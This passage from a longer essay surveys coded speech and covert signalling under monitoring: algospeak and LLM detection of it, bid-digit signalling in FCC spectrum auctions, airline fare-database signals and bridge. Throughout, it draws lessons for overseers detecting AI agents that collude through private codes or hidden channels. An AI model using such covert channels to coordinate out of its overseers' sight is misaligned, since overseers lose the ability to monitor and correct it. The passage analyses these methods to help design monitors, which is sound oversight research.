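*Breaking the Cloak!* (2025) describes software that compares every stretch of a post with a list of abusive words and flags anything that could sound the same. This still produces many false matches, especially when the abusive word is a single character. According to the paper, a disguise can also become more common than the original word. Chinese social media users now write "spicy chicken", which sounds like the word for "garbage", more often than "garbage" itself.

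The estimate of 15 hours per banned word assumed human readers. Language models have since made it much cheaper to read every post, which shortens the delay, but a model still has to work out whether "spicy chicken" means the food or an insult.

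## Coded speech under platform moderation, and models that try to read it

Moderation software on Western platforms has led people to use substitute words much like those on Weibo. On TikTok, a short-video platform, people write "unalive" instead of "dead" because they expect software to hide or remove videos that mention death. Such wording is usually called algospeak. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) defines it as language that speakers deliberately change so that fully automated moderation is less likely to detect it but their audience can still understand it. This makes it unlike most secret languages, which keep other people out.

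### Restricted tags on Instagram

In 2012 Instagram began to restrict hashtags used by communities that promote eating disorders, removing some from search results and putting warnings on others. Chancellor and colleagues (2016), in *Instagram Content Moderation and Lexical Variation in Pro-Eating Disorder Communities*, examined 2.5 million posts from 2011 to 2014. The 17 restricted tags they studied had about 40 altered spellings each on average, and the spellings became more complex over time. Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017), in *Characterizing Online Community Practices with Orthographic Variation*, found that altered spellings also grew more frequent in a set of more than two million posts.

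Participation and support for eating disorders were 15 to 30 percent higher in the communities that used the altered spellings. Their content was also more severe, dealing with self-harm, isolation and thoughts of suicide more often than posts in the wider community, according to *Banning Words on Instagram Doesn't Help* (2016) from Georgia Tech, the researchers' university.

The full headline of that summary includes the claim that banning words "makes it worse", which is stronger than the evidence supports. The people most committed to the community may also have been the most willing to learn a new spelling. If so, posts with altered spellings would look more severe even if the restrictions had changed nobody's behaviour. A count of posts also cannot show how many people gave up when their searches stopped working. The study is much better evidence that banning exact spellings did not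 stop the community from communicating.

The researchers suggested leaving the tags searchable and adding links to help organisations, or having the search box suggest terms related to recovery. An overseer of AI agents could similarly leave a known code alone and watch which agents use it, since a ban would push them towards signs the overseer has not yet listed. But this only makes sense if someone can step in before the messages do harm.

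### What TikTok creators thought they were avoiding

Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed 19 creators in the US, the UK and Canada who had between 14,000 and 554,000 followers. Most had received at least one notice that they had broken TikTok's rules, and all of them considered the videos in question harmless. A creator who posted about books disguised the word "murder" when discussing fictional murders. A sex educator used an emoji to try to avoid another notice about nudity.

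Five of the creators suspected TikTok of shadowbanning them, which means secretly showing their videos to fewer people. Three others thought creators might blame shadowbanning when a video simply did badly, and one of them called algospeak a "hyper-paranoid kind of language". TikTok gave the creators no way to find out who was right.

Seven creators interviewed by Klug and colleagues believed that written algospeak no longer worked well and had moved on to newer tricks, including emoji and gestures. One reasoned that the software would never work out what he meant by widening his eyes and nodding at the camera. The creators' beliefs about the monitor were enough to cause this displacement. The researchers recruited people they had already seen using algospeak, so the interviews can't show how common it is.

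### Two hundred thousand film summaries

Zhao (2026), in *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation*, measured the practice on a much larger scale. He collected 200,913 videos from 96 YouTube channels that summarise films in Chinese, with captions embedded in the picture. At least 73 of the channels also operated on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, where they usually had many more followers. He used software to extract the captions, and the language model GPT-4o to find words in which Latin letters had replaced Chinese characters and suggest the original words. He then checked every entry by hand to produce a dictionary of 2,067 altered terms.

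About 80 percent of the channels altered words, but only 15 percent of the videos contained an alteration. Creators were most likely to disguise words about killing, followed by words about poison or drugs and words about weapons. Even words about killing appeared unaltered more than 94 percent of the time. Across all topics, Zhao counted about 90,000 alterations in 3.3 million uses of the words in the dictionary, or 2.7 percent. The true rate is higher because he did not count emoji, missing characters or euphemisms. He could not estimate how many alterations the model had missed.

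Creators also disguised words such as "first" and "most" about 10,000 times. Chinese advertising law forbids such absolute claims, and Douyin enforces the ban on merchants, but a film summary is not usually an advertisement. A vice president of Douyin has said that the restriction does not apply to ordinary users and that circulating lists of sensitive words are rumours. The creators kept altering words anyway, but left the original words in the soundtrack, where any platform that transcribed the audio would find them.

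Zhao then restored the original wording in a 5 percent sample of the captions and ran it through two commercial tools that creators use to check their scripts. The results differed from the creators' own judgments of what was risky. The tools flagged only 61 of the 171 words that creators had altered, and raised about 4,000 flags on words that creators had left alone.

Zhao concludes that creators' beliefs about moderation drive algospeak more than the moderation itself does. His evidence is indirect, because he neither interviewed the creators nor observed Douyin's moderation, and a company's public assurances may not match what its software does. The TikTok creators had also received penalties before they changed their wording. But in both studies, people who couldn't see the rules acted on guesses, some of which were probably wrong.

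### The cost of secret rules

Zhao's findings suggest that when an overseer keeps its rules secret so that nobody can work around them, innocent people start using codes too. If 80 percent of creators disguise something, a disguised word is very weak evidence that its author has anything to hide. Ordinary and coded messages have then become harder to tell apart by Cachin's measure.

Zhao's data on advertising hint at what clearer rules might do. Creators altered fewer words overall in the 498 videos where they had inserted their own advertisement. But in those videos they disguised 3.0 percent of the absolute terms that the advertising law restricts, compared with 2.2 percent in other videos that the same channels posted on the same day. Creators may be careful about what a clear rule forbids, but careful about everything when a rule is unclear. Zhao could not explain why these creators relaxed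 about other topics.

An overseer can state a rule without revealing its enforcement methods. The company in the review-team example could tell its agents plainly not to trade approvals, without telling them which statistical checks it runs. It could also test whether this secrecy changes how the agents write by giving them the same task with and without a warning about an unspecified monitor, then comparing their vocabulary.

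### Can language models read the codes?

Language models catch some of the coded speech that keyword filters miss, but not all of it. The best recent measurements come from Google Maps reviews in which Chinese-speaking customers disguise complaints so that the owner of the business won't understand them. One review says "newspaper eat" to mean "not tasty", because the Chinese for "not tasty", *bù hǎochī*, sounds like *bào chī* when spoken quickly, and *bào* can mean "newspaper".

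Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, assembled 7,744 reviews, 900 of which contained coded language, and asked five models whether each review contained a code. They did not score the models' translations of the codes, but in a related test they had the models predict how many stars the customer had given. The models saw the coded reviews in their original form, with the codes translated into plain words, and with the codes blanked out. The error in the table is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual stars.

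| Model | Coded reviews found | Flags that were correct | F1 score | Error with codes left in | Error with codes translated | Error with codes blanked out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79% | 77% | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 1.16 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 92% | 67% | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80% | 69% | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43% | 80% | 0.56 | 1.90 | 1.27 | 1.60 |
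| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 35% | 0.46 | 1.30 | 0.89 | 0.93 |

The F1 score combines the first two measures, and a perfect detector would score 1. The leading models of late 2026 are well ahead of all five models and would probably do better.

A monitor with DeepSeek's scores would be less useful on ordinary traffic, where codes are much rarer. When Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews individually, they found codes in only 19, or 0.35 percent, compared with 12 percent of the full benchmark. If the model kept the same error rates on 10,000 ordinary reviews, it would find about 28 of the 35 coded ones and wrongly flag about 310 others, so only about one flag in twelve would be correct. The real share of correct flags might be higher, because the benchmark includes many harmless reviews that the researchers examined because they resembled coded ones.

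The star ratings give some idea of how much the models understood. Translating the codes helped Qwen and Llama a lot and GPT-5-mini a little, so these models had probably missed some of the meaning. DeepSeek gained nothing from the translation but did much worse when the codes were blanked out, which suggests it already understood many of them. Gemini's error hardly changed, so the test can't show whether it understood the codes or just didn't need them.

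Qwen and Llama made larger errors when coded terms were left in than when they were blanked out, apparently because the models interpreted the terms literally. A weak monitor may therefore do better to ignore a strange word than to interpret it literally.

Some of the codes hid nothing important. The most common one, with 102 uses, is a playful spelling of a grammatical particle. Wan and colleagues found most of the coded reviews in the benchmark by searching for known codes, adding any new ones they came across to the list and searching again. They acknowledge that this would miss a code that was on none of their lists and that nobody recognised, and a censor's files have the same gap.

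### Suspicion without understanding

Fillies and colleagues disguised 20 false statements about COVID-19 in seven ways, altering between one and five words each time, to produce 700 versions. Seven language models judged whether each version was misinformation and, in a separate test of understanding, tried to restore the original words.

The models generally got worse at restoring the original words and at flagging the statements as the researchers altered more words, though common misspellings caused little trouble. When the researchers swapped in unrelated code words, all seven models became unable to restore most of the words before they stopped flagging most of the statements. Presumably the unaltered words still revealed the subject. So a monitor can correctly flag a message that it can't decode.

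The models in this experiment also stood in for human readers, so the results can't show how much disguise people would tolerate. The results also wouldn't apply to someone who already had a list of the code words, because that person could decode them all.

### Censors that use models

Chinese censors already use AI on a large scale, but there is little public evidence of how well it interprets coded speech. The best-known evidence is a dataset that Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found on an unsecured server linked to the Chinese technology company Baidu. TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes 133,000 examples, including a complaint about rural poverty, and presents them as material for a system that flags content the government considers sensitive.

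China Media Project's *China's AI Content Dragnet* (2025) analysed a small part of the dataset. Every article in that part came with the same instruction, which told a language model to sort the article into one of 38 categories for "public opinion monitoring". Military information, social developments and current affairs had the highest priority. The study could not confirm that Baidu had created the dataset, and the dataset's exact purpose remains unclear.

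Sorting articles by subject is also much easier than reading a disguised complaint. Even then the results were uneven, since reports about officials jailed for corruption turned up in two categories. The leak is decent evidence that someone in China has automated part of the monitoring of public opinion, but it doesn't show that the model can decode disguised speech.

People still do much of the censoring in China. According to a report by the Australian broadcaster ABC, carried by RNZ (2025), AI scans every post first, but the country still relies on hundreds of thousands of human moderators. The Hong Kong activist Nathan Law (2026) also writes, in *China's AI-Empowered Censorship*, that software filters or flags posts and people make the final decision, particularly in ambiguous cases.

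Law thinks repression itself weakens the censors' software, because the more people censor themselves or speak in code, the fewer clear examples of dissent there are for training a model. He advises Chinese dissidents on foreign platforms to write plainly so that the censors can't collect examples of coded language there. The argument is plausible, but his essay doesn't measure how much accuracy the censors lose.

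An overseer of AI agents can work around this shortage by telling some instances to collude in a test and training a monitor on the codes they produce. Those codes may differ from the ones agents would develop on their own. Fillies and colleagues acknowledge a similar weakness in their study, because they wrote the disguised messages themselves and real users might invent different disguises.

### Why a private code is harder to catch

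A monitor can learn any code that strangers can learn. In 2024, protesters in Taiwan expected Meta to show political posts to fewer people on its platforms, so they called their movement Qing Niao, or "bluebird", which looks and sounds like Qing Dao, the place where they were protesting. Weener and Chang (2026), in *The First Mass Protest on Threads*, later gathered 62,321 posts from Meta's platform Threads by searching for that one word, as any moderator could have done. In a random sample of 100 of these posts, 97 were about Taiwan or social mobilisation.

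A public code also needs a lot of repetition, which gives a monitor many chances to notice it. Of the 184 codes in the Google Maps reviews, 111 appeared only once. A monitor that read a random 1 percent of messages would have a 64 percent chance of seeing a code used 102 times, but only a 1 percent chance of seeing one used once. Wan and colleagues observe that simple and funny codes spread most easily and then conceal their meaning less and less.

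Two people who want to deceive a monitor can avoid these problems. They can agree on a meaning in advance or refer to something only they know about, use the sign once, and then replace it. They never need to give newcomers a hint. Velvalee Dickinson's damaged dolls had to make sense only to the people she was writing to. A private conversation in plain words offers much less protection, because the secrecy comes from the shared knowledge. Law describes a WeChat user whose joke to a colleague about a remark on immortality by Xi Jinping was never delivered.

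Detection rates for algospeak probably overstate how often an overseer would catch agents using a private code. Agents that share weights are an unusual case, however. If two instances that have never exchanged a message both understand a sign because of their common training, another copy of the model could probably understand it too, and the overseer can run as many copies as it likes. It could show a fresh copy the suspicious post and ask what a reviewer should do next, although the copy may share the reviewers' blind spots. If the sign got its meaning from earlier messages or stored notes, the copy would need those records as well.

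## Rule changes in spectrum auctions and airline pricing

An overseer who can't read a private code can still remove the digits, dates or labels that carry it. US authorities tried this with companies that bid for radio spectrum and with airlines that shared a fare database. Bids, fares and seat numbers are on record, so economists could look for changes in the companies' behaviour without decoding every message.

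### Market numbers in the last three digits

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates the US airwaves, has auctioned licences to use radio frequencies since 1994. Between August 1996 and January 1997 it sold 1,479 licences for mobile phone services, three in each of 493 local markets. The three licences in a market, called the D, E and F blocks, were nearly identical, but only smaller companies could bid for the F block. All the licences were on sale at once, and in each round companies could raise the bid on any of them. The auction ended only when a round passed without a new bid. After every round the FCC published each bid and the bidder's name.

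Bids often ran to hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, but companies could choose them to the exact dollar. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) describes how some companies used the last three digits to name a market. US West and McLeod kept outbidding each other for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market number 378. In round 59, US West bid $875,000 for Rochester and $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had been the highest bidder since round 24 with $287,000. McLeod could see from the last three digits that the Waterloo bid was a punishment for bidding on Rochester.

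McLeod had to bid $345,000 to retake Waterloo, $58,000 more than before. It then bid for Rochester again. In round 64, US West raised its Rochester bid to $1,059,000 and bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another Iowa market that McLeod held. By then, US West had punished McLeod in five markets. McLeod retook Marshalltown but made no further bid for Rochester.

An honest bidder has no reason to care about the last three digits of such a large sum. Marshall and Marx argue in *The Vulnerability of Auctions to Bidder Collusion* that this is why auction designers who were not thinking about collusion failed to see that bidders could use those digits to collude. An overseer of AI agents could look for similar details that an agent can vary without harming its work.

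Some of these details also have innocent uses. In the 1996 auction, 1,551 bids ended in 1, probably because the bidders hoped to beat a rival's round number by a dollar. The bidder NorthCoast ended many of its bids with 011 as a signature. In earlier auctions, the phone company GTE had signed its bids with 483, which spells GTE on a telephone keypad. A monitor that flagged every bid with a distinctive ending would have mistaken these signatures for threats like the one over Rochester.

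Cramton and Schwartz therefore looked at the companies' behaviour as well as the digits. They wrote a program to search all 23,157 bids for cases where a company had just lost a licence to a rival and then bid on a licence the rival held, in a market where the company had shown no recent interest. The program found 559 candidates from round 40 onwards. The researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 37 bouts of signalling, some lasting several rounds. They rejected many ambiguous cases, including some where the rival gave way at once, so they probably missed some of the most effective threats.

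In 14 of the 37 bouts, the bids contained no market number. NorthCoast, for example, was competing with NextWave for Canton, Ohio, when it suddenly bid on Harrisburg, Pennsylvania, which NextWave had held for more than 100 rounds. NextWave retook Harrisburg and left Canton to NorthCoast. Two companies that have just fought over a market can both guess what a sudden bid elsewhere means. Companies won the licence they wanted in 7 of the 14 bouts without market numbers and in 12 of the 23 with them, so the numbers do not seem to have helped much, though the samples are small.

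### What the threats were worth

Six of the 153 registered bidders signalled regularly. They won 476 of the 1,479 licences, or about 40 percent of the spectrum on sale, measured by population. On the D and E blocks they paid about $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for everyone else. Part of this difference is due to Sprint, which did not signal and paid far more than other companies. Without Sprint, the bidders outside the six paid $3.58. The six still paid significantly less when Cramton and Schwartz controlled for Sprint and for features of each market, such as its population and the number of early bidders. On the F block, where competition was stiffer, the two groups paid almost the same before these adjustments.

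The licences that companies won by signalling were not clearly cheaper than others. Cramton and Schwartz used markets without signalling to predict what these licences should have cost, and estimated that the FCC had lost $12 million to $18 million on them, in an auction that raised more than $2 billion. The punishments also pushed up the price of licences such as Waterloo, which brought the FCC about $5.5 million.

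Cramton and Schwartz give two reasons not to conclude that signalling was harmless. Companies threatened rivals mainly over licences that both sides badly wanted and that would have been expensive anyway. A threat can also keep prices down in markets where nobody has to carry it out. They compare dismissing signalling on this evidence to dismissing price wars as a way for a cartel to keep prices high.

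This explanation is plausible, but six companies are a small sample. AT&T alone won 223 of the 476 licences, so its bidding skill or choice of markets could account for much of the difference. Cramton and Schwartz describe their evidence as circumstantial and make no claim about what any bidder intended. Still, an overseer who has caught some agents trading approvals should compare all of their approvals with those of other agents, because the messages may mention only the contested findings, and the agents may have settled the rest without sending messages.

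### A menu of nine bids

The FCC responded by no longer letting bidders type in their own amounts. From its sixteenth auction onwards, they had to pick a bid from an on-screen menu. Bajari and Yeo (2008), in *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, explain that the menu usually had nine amounts, starting with the lowest acceptable bid and rising in steps of roughly 10 percent. The menu also prevented typing errors, which had led several companies to bid ten times what they meant to. The FCC limited withdrawals too, because a company could threaten a rival with a bid and then withdraw it in a later round at almost no cost.

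Three free digits can take 1,000 values, or about 10 bits, while a choice from a menu of nine amounts carries at most 3.2 bits. A bidder could still spell out one of 493 market numbers with three menu choices, but it would be expensive. The digits 378 added only $378 to the bid for Waterloo, while each step up a menu would have added about $30,000.

But bidders still chose which licence to bid on. With 1,479 licences on sale, that choice can carry 10.5 bits, slightly more than the three digits. Signalling this way is risky, because a company that bids on a licence it doesn't want may have to buy it. The FCC could hardly remove this choice, since the purpose of the auction was to find out who wanted which licences. The company in the review-team example could remove the equivalent choice by assigning each finding to a reviewer.

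A 2006 case shows apparent retaliation under the nine-amount menu. T-Mobile had led the bidding for Hawaii from round 55 until a smaller company, Cavalier Wireless, outbid it. In round 117, T-Mobile bid for Hawaii again and also for Columbia, Missouri, where Cavalier had led since round 62. T-Mobile made no other bid for Columbia. Cavalier retook Columbia in the next round and never bid for Hawaii again. T-Mobile may have had another reason for bidding on Columbia, but the sequence looks just like NorthCoast's treatment of NextWave ten years earlier.

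Bajari and Yeo compared bidding in four large auctions. The earliest, the C block sale, ended a few months before the auction that Cramton and Schwartz studied.

| Auction | Amounts a bidder could choose from | Bids above the minimum | Bids more than 5% above the minimum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C block, 1995–96 | Any amount | 48.7% | 4.3% |
| Auction 35, 2000–01 | Nine | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| Advanced wireless (AWS-1), 2006 | Nine | 1.5% | 1.1% |
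| 700 MHz, 2008 | One or three | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The later menus account for most of the fall in bids above the minimum, from 48.7 percent of bids to about 1 percent. In the C block auction, a company could bid a dollar more than the minimum or round up to the next thousand, and about nine in ten of the bids above the minimum were no more than 5 percent above it. The later menus offered almost nothing in that range. They still allowed bigger jumps, which fell from 4.3 percent to about 1 percent. That fall is a better guide to any change in behaviour, but even this comparison is uncertain, because the C block auction had many more small bidders and no minimum opening bids.

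Bajari and Yeo also ran a test that depends much less on the menu. A company that bids only for what it wants at current prices should switch from one group of licences to another only if the second group has become cheaper relative to the first. An observer can check this from the bids without knowing how much any company values the licences. In the C block auction, some companies broke the rule in almost every round before the 93rd, but in the 2008 auction, no company broke it in most rounds after the 33rd.

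A company can break the rule for selfish reasons, without colluding. A consultant to GTE has described how, in the early rounds of one auction, its team bid on licences it did not want. GTE did this because companies that bid on too little lost the right to bid later, and because it wanted to hide which markets it valued most. An outcome test of this kind can therefore show an overseer where to look for collusion, but cannot prove it.

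### Hiding the bidders' names

T-Mobile could punish Cavalier because it knew who had outbid it and what else that company held. The FCC had planned to hide this information in the 2006 auction only if competition looked weak. It compared the amount of spectrum that bidders had qualified to bid for with the amount on sale, and set the threshold at three to one. The ratio was 3.04, so the names stayed public. In the 2008 auction, the FCC published only the highest bid on each licence until the sale was over.

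MetroPCS and some other bidders objected to anonymous bidding. They argued that small companies need to know who else is bidding, because a big rival's interest reassures their lenders that a licence is worth the price. Peter Cramton, who had helped to document code bidding, argued in a letter on behalf of AT&T that anonymity would make the auction less efficient. Names can also help honest bidders, for instance by indicating which technical standards neighbouring networks will use, as Marshall and Marx note.

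Bajari and Yeo counted bouts of retaliation in the 2006 and 2008 auctions. Their loosest criteria required a company to bid on a licence it had never sought for its own sake, shortly after that licence's leading bidder had outbid it elsewhere. They found 317 such bouts in 2006 and 275 in 2008. Their strictest criteria also required the target and motive to be unmistakable, and the company to keep up the punishment for as long as the rival kept bidding and then stop. Only 38 bouts in 2006 and 17 in 2008 met these criteria. The 2008 auction had more than twice as many bids, so the rate under the strictest criteria fell from about 23 to 5 per 10,000 bids.

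In 2008, 17 bouts looked like retaliation even though no bidder could see whom to punish. Some companies may have guessed, but others probably matched the pattern by chance. If all 17 were coincidences, and 2006 had just as many, 21 of the 38 bouts in 2006 would be left to explain. By the same reasoning, most of the hundreds of bouts counted under the loosest criteria could be coincidences. To estimate how many suspicious patterns are coincidences, an overseer of AI agents could hide the authors' names in a random half of the work and compare the number of patterns in each half.

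Bajari and Yeo do not consider their evidence conclusive. The licences, the companies and the industry all changed between auctions, and the bid menu shrank in the same year that bidders' names were hidden. Bidders may have found subtler ways to signal, or there may have been little collusion before. One of their measures also moved in the wrong direction. Companies that were already the highest bidder raised their own bids 12 times in 2006 and 265 times in 2008, although a company that only wants to win cheaply has little reason to do this.

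There is also a theoretical case for hiding bidders' names. Marshall and Marx point out that the winner in many bidding rings pays the members who held back, so the others must be able to see who won. If the auctioneer hides names, a member can bid under a second identity and win without paying the others. Such betrayals can end a ring. At a government timber auction in 1985, three companies agreed to let one of them win and then share the logs. The winner never shared them, and the head of one of the cheated companies became the prosecution's main witness.

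Marshall and Marx expect secrecy to work best against rings that form for a single sale, and to do little against large cartels whose members deal with each other constantly and can settle accounts elsewhere. Agents that work on one project for weeks are more like the large cartels, unless the overseer replaces them or clears their memory between tasks.

### Fares that nobody could buy

Airlines had used a similar system of threats and labels several years before the spectrum auctions. The major US airlines jointly owned the Airline Tariff Publishing Company, which collected fares from almost every domestic carrier at least once each working day and sent them to the airlines and to travel agents' reservation systems. The Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (1992) explains how, in the government's view, airlines used this database to negotiate with one another.

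An airline could attach a first ticket date to a fare, the day customers could start buying it. To raise fares on 50 routes, for example, it would enter the higher fares with a first ticket date two weeks away and mark them all with the same footnote label to show that they belonged together. Customers could still buy the old fares, so the airline lost no sales while it waited. Rivals who agreed entered the same fares with the same date. Others proposed different fares or routes, and the airlines kept postponing the date until everyone matched. Airlines used last ticket dates, on which a fare was due to end, in the same way when they wanted rivals to drop a discount.

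The Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company, et al* (1994) describes an example from April 1989. American Airlines had introduced discounts on a few flights between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta offered the same discounts on all of its flights there. American extended its own discounts to every flight, but set a last ticket date only a few days away. It also entered a version limited to two flights, which would go on sale later. Then it entered the same low fares between Dallas and Atlanta, both Delta hubs, with the same footnote label and last ticket date. A Delta employee described these fares as "obvious retaliation". Delta limited its discounts to two flights, and American withdrew the Dallas–Atlanta fares before their stated end date. Many travellers between Dallas and Chicago then paid up to $138 more for a return ticket.

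The footnote label, like the digits 378, linked a punishment in one market to the offence in another. Without it, a rival might have mistaken the cheap Atlanta fares for an ordinary price cut and responded with cuts of its own.

The government identified more than fifty such agreements. An economist working for it examined 29 of the 400 routes affected by one agreement and estimated that passengers on those routes had paid at least $11 million too much. The Los Angeles Times' *Six Airlines Settle Suit Over Fares* (1994) reported a total overcharge of up to $1.9 billion, while Deseret News reported up to $500 million. All eight airlines settled, so no court tested these claims at trial. American later stressed that none of the carriers had admitted wrongdoing.

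The government's evidence on ticket dates would be useful to anyone deciding which fields to remove from a form. The government compared the dates with what later happened and found that they were wrong 54 percent of the time. In 28 percent of cases, a fare was still on sale at least fifteen days after its supposed last day. Honest readers get little use from a field that is wrong so often.

The government also considered who could read the labels. The travel agents' systems showed fares for one route at a time and left out the footnote labels. Only the airlines had software that could sort thousands of changes and find the connections between them. This resembles the sentinel test for hidden information, with the travel agents as the outsiders who got no benefit from the labels.

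### What the decrees removed

The government sued in December 1992. United and USAir settled the same day, and the database company and the other six airlines settled in March 1994. The settlements were consent decrees, court orders that both sides accept without a trial. The decrees left the database running but removed much of what the airlines had used to communicate.

Airlines could no longer enter fares with a first ticket date. They could use last ticket dates only in narrow circumstances, mainly when they had advertised the date to the public or were matching another airline's sale. The decrees also banned empty footnotes, multiple labels for identical footnotes, and fare codes with extra meanings, such as a code that contained a rival's initials. The 1994 decree barred the database company from sending fare changes to the airlines earlier or more often than to the reservation systems.

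The government expected the airlines to look for other ways to share planned fares. In its 1992 statement, it named press releases and travel dates (when a passenger may fly, as opposed to when the fare is on sale) as two possibilities. The decrees therefore prohibited airlines from sharing any information about planned fares, in any form. But they allowed general public statements, for example that rising costs would probably lead to higher fares, because the government thought these were too vague to help airlines coordinate.

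### Prices after the settlement

Miller (2010), in *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, compared markets that the case was more likely to affect with markets it was less likely to affect. Prices fell in response to the investigation but rose again after the settlement, and the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. Miller concludes that the case had "at best a temporary effect" on collusion.

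Miller also looked at multimarket contact, where the same airlines compete on many routes and can punish each other on any of them. It mattered less for a time and then became important again. This would make sense if airlines had stopped punishing each other across routes and later resumed, but price data alone cannot show how they communicated or whether they needed to. The government had said that some coordination was inevitable, because few airlines serve each route and all can see current fares within a day or so.

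The investigation may have restrained the airlines more than the ban did. While the government was collecting evidence, an airline that matched a rival's increase risked adding to the case against it. Once the case was over, the airlines knew which practices to avoid. Similarly, an overseer who announces an inquiry into AI agents, introduces a new rule and measures the results a week later could credit the rule with an improvement that will last only as long as the inquiry.

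The same database provides the clearest sign of displacement. In 2002, American changed its advance purchase rules so that customers had to book certain fares four days earlier. The Department of Justice's *Petition of the United States for an Order to Show Cause* alleges that American gave these fares a future first travel date that meant little or nothing to customers. Until that date, American ran little risk of losing passengers to airlines that had not matched the change. When some airlines did not match it, American entered low fares at their hubs, some with footnotes containing the same travel dates as the new fares. If the allegation is correct, travel dates now served the purposes of both the ticket dates and the footnote labels.

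American agreed to pay $3 million, and the settlement barred it from using travel dates when it starts or matches a fare increase (Department of Justice, *Justice Department Settles Civil Contempt Claim Against American Airlines Inc*, 2004). The company called the matter a "technical dispute" and again admitted no wrongdoing (Breaking Travel News, *American Settles Consent Decree Dispute*).

The government had named this exact substitute ten years earlier and had a rule that covered it, but did not file its petition until August 2004, about two years after the fares appeared and four days before the decree expired. An overseer who can predict where signalling will move next should start checking there on the day the ban starts. With AI agents, that check may have to work within hours, given how soon OpenAI's agents found another feature of the package store.

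### "Capacity discipline"

Airlines can also keep fares high by offering fewer seats. In 2015 the Justice Department began to investigate whether large airlines had coordinated such cuts, and passengers sued. The lawsuits focused on executives' public remarks, many of them made in earnings calls, where a company discusses its quarterly results with analysts and reporters. Executives often praised "capacity discipline", meaning restraint in adding seats. In 2012 Delta's chief executive said, "You've heard us consistently state that we must be disciplined with capacity."

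In *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021) tested whether airlines offered fewer seats after such remarks. They collected 520 transcripts of calls by 11 airlines from late 2002 to 2016. They used software to find the phrase and read another 248 transcripts for the same idea in other words. The seven long-established "legacy" carriers, such as American, Delta and United, raised the idea in 41 percent of their calls. The researchers then compared the number of seats on each route over the three months after a round of calls, allowing for lasting differences between routes and for each carrier's overall growth or decline in that quarter.

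When at least two legacy carriers served a route and all of them had talked about capacity discipline, they offered 2.0 percent fewer seats on average. The estimated reduction was 1.5 percent in a model that also let each carrier's behavior vary with the rivals it faced on a route. Fares rose by about 0.6 percent, but that estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change.

Executives may simply have been telling investors about cuts their company had already decided to make. Aryal and colleagues checked this by looking at cases where only some of the carriers had spoken.

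| Who had talked about capacity discipline | Change in seats |
| --- | --- |
| Every legacy carrier on the route, with at least two present | −2.0% |
| Only the carrier itself | +1.7% |
| All but one of the legacy carriers | −0.2%, not significant |
| All of a carrier's legacy rivals, but not the carrier itself | −0.1%, not significant |
| A legacy carrier with no competitor on the route | +0.3% to +2.6%, depending on the model |

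Seats did not fall when a carrier spoke alone or had the route to itself, as they should have if the remarks had only described each company's own plans. It is harder to rule out that something else, such as local trends that the controls missed, led all the carriers on a route to speak and cut seats at the same time. The study also covers a period of bankruptcies and mergers, for which many transcripts are missing.

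The airlines' public talk of "capacity discipline" may continue their earlier communication about fares. All seven legacy carriers in the study had been defendants in the 1992 case. The decrees had made it harder for them to exchange exact fares in private but had not restricted general public statements. "Capacity discipline" is a very general phrase, and it concerns seats, while the decrees dealt with fares. Airlines can't easily observe each other's true selling prices or the reasons for a change in demand, and later work by Awaya and Krishna suggests that even vague talk can help a cartel under such conditions.

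But the study does not prove that the decrees moved signalling from the database to the calls. Its data begin eight years after the last decree took effect, so they can't show whether executives talked this way less often when the airlines could still negotiate through the database. The decrees had also expired before most of the calls. To show that signalling had moved, researchers would need transcripts from before 1992 and, ideally, a comparison with similar companies that the decrees did not cover. Research by Bourveau, She and Žaldokas, which Aryal and colleagues cite, hints at a wider pattern. As the authorities pursued cartels more vigorously, US companies began to publish more detail about their customers, contracts and products in their financial reports.

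The courts have not decided what the remarks meant either. Good Jobs First records that American Airlines paid $45 million in 2019 to settle its part of the passengers' lawsuit. According to Competition Policy International, a spokesman said the company had done nothing wrong and wanted to avoid the cost of fighting the case.

Investors need to know what a company plans to do, so regulators can't ban earnings calls, and they can't stop rival airlines from listening to a public call. AI agents also have to report their plans, but their overseer can receive every report in full and keep the other agents from reading it.

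## Contract bridge, where one channel after another was closed

The organisers of a contract bridge tournament control almost everything the players touch, whereas regulators could not dictate how many seats an airline offered. Four people play in two fixed pairs, and at first nobody can see their partner's 13 cards. Partners may tell each other about their hands only through their bids and the cards they play, and they must explain to their opponents what these mean. The opponents, and often officials, watch them do this. Many pairs have practised together for years. Bridge partners are much like instances of one model working under a monitor, because they share habits, have a permitted channel in full view, and would gain by passing on a little more than the rules allow.

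The players first bid for the right to set a target. One member of the winning pair, the declarer, then plays both of the pair's hands, with the partner's cards, called the dummy, face up. The other pair defends and plays the first card, the opening lead. Boonstra and Meester (2024) explain in *A Bayesian framework for analyzing alleged cheating in sports through hidden codes* why small hints matter so much. A defender can see 26 cards, and the other 26 are split between their partner and the declarer. A defender who learns that their partner lacks the ace of spades therefore knows that the declarer has it, and experts can often deduce much more from one such fact.

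### From the voice to the feet

A player who bids aloud can say "one heart" confidently or doubtfully. With a bidding box, the player silently shows a printed card, which removes tone of voice and choice of words. Bridge has only 38 possible calls, so the card still conveys everything a call may legitimately mean. This is the clean separation of meaning from form that Anderson and Petitcolas thought an active warden needs. But players using a bidding box can still signal with their faces, hands and timing.

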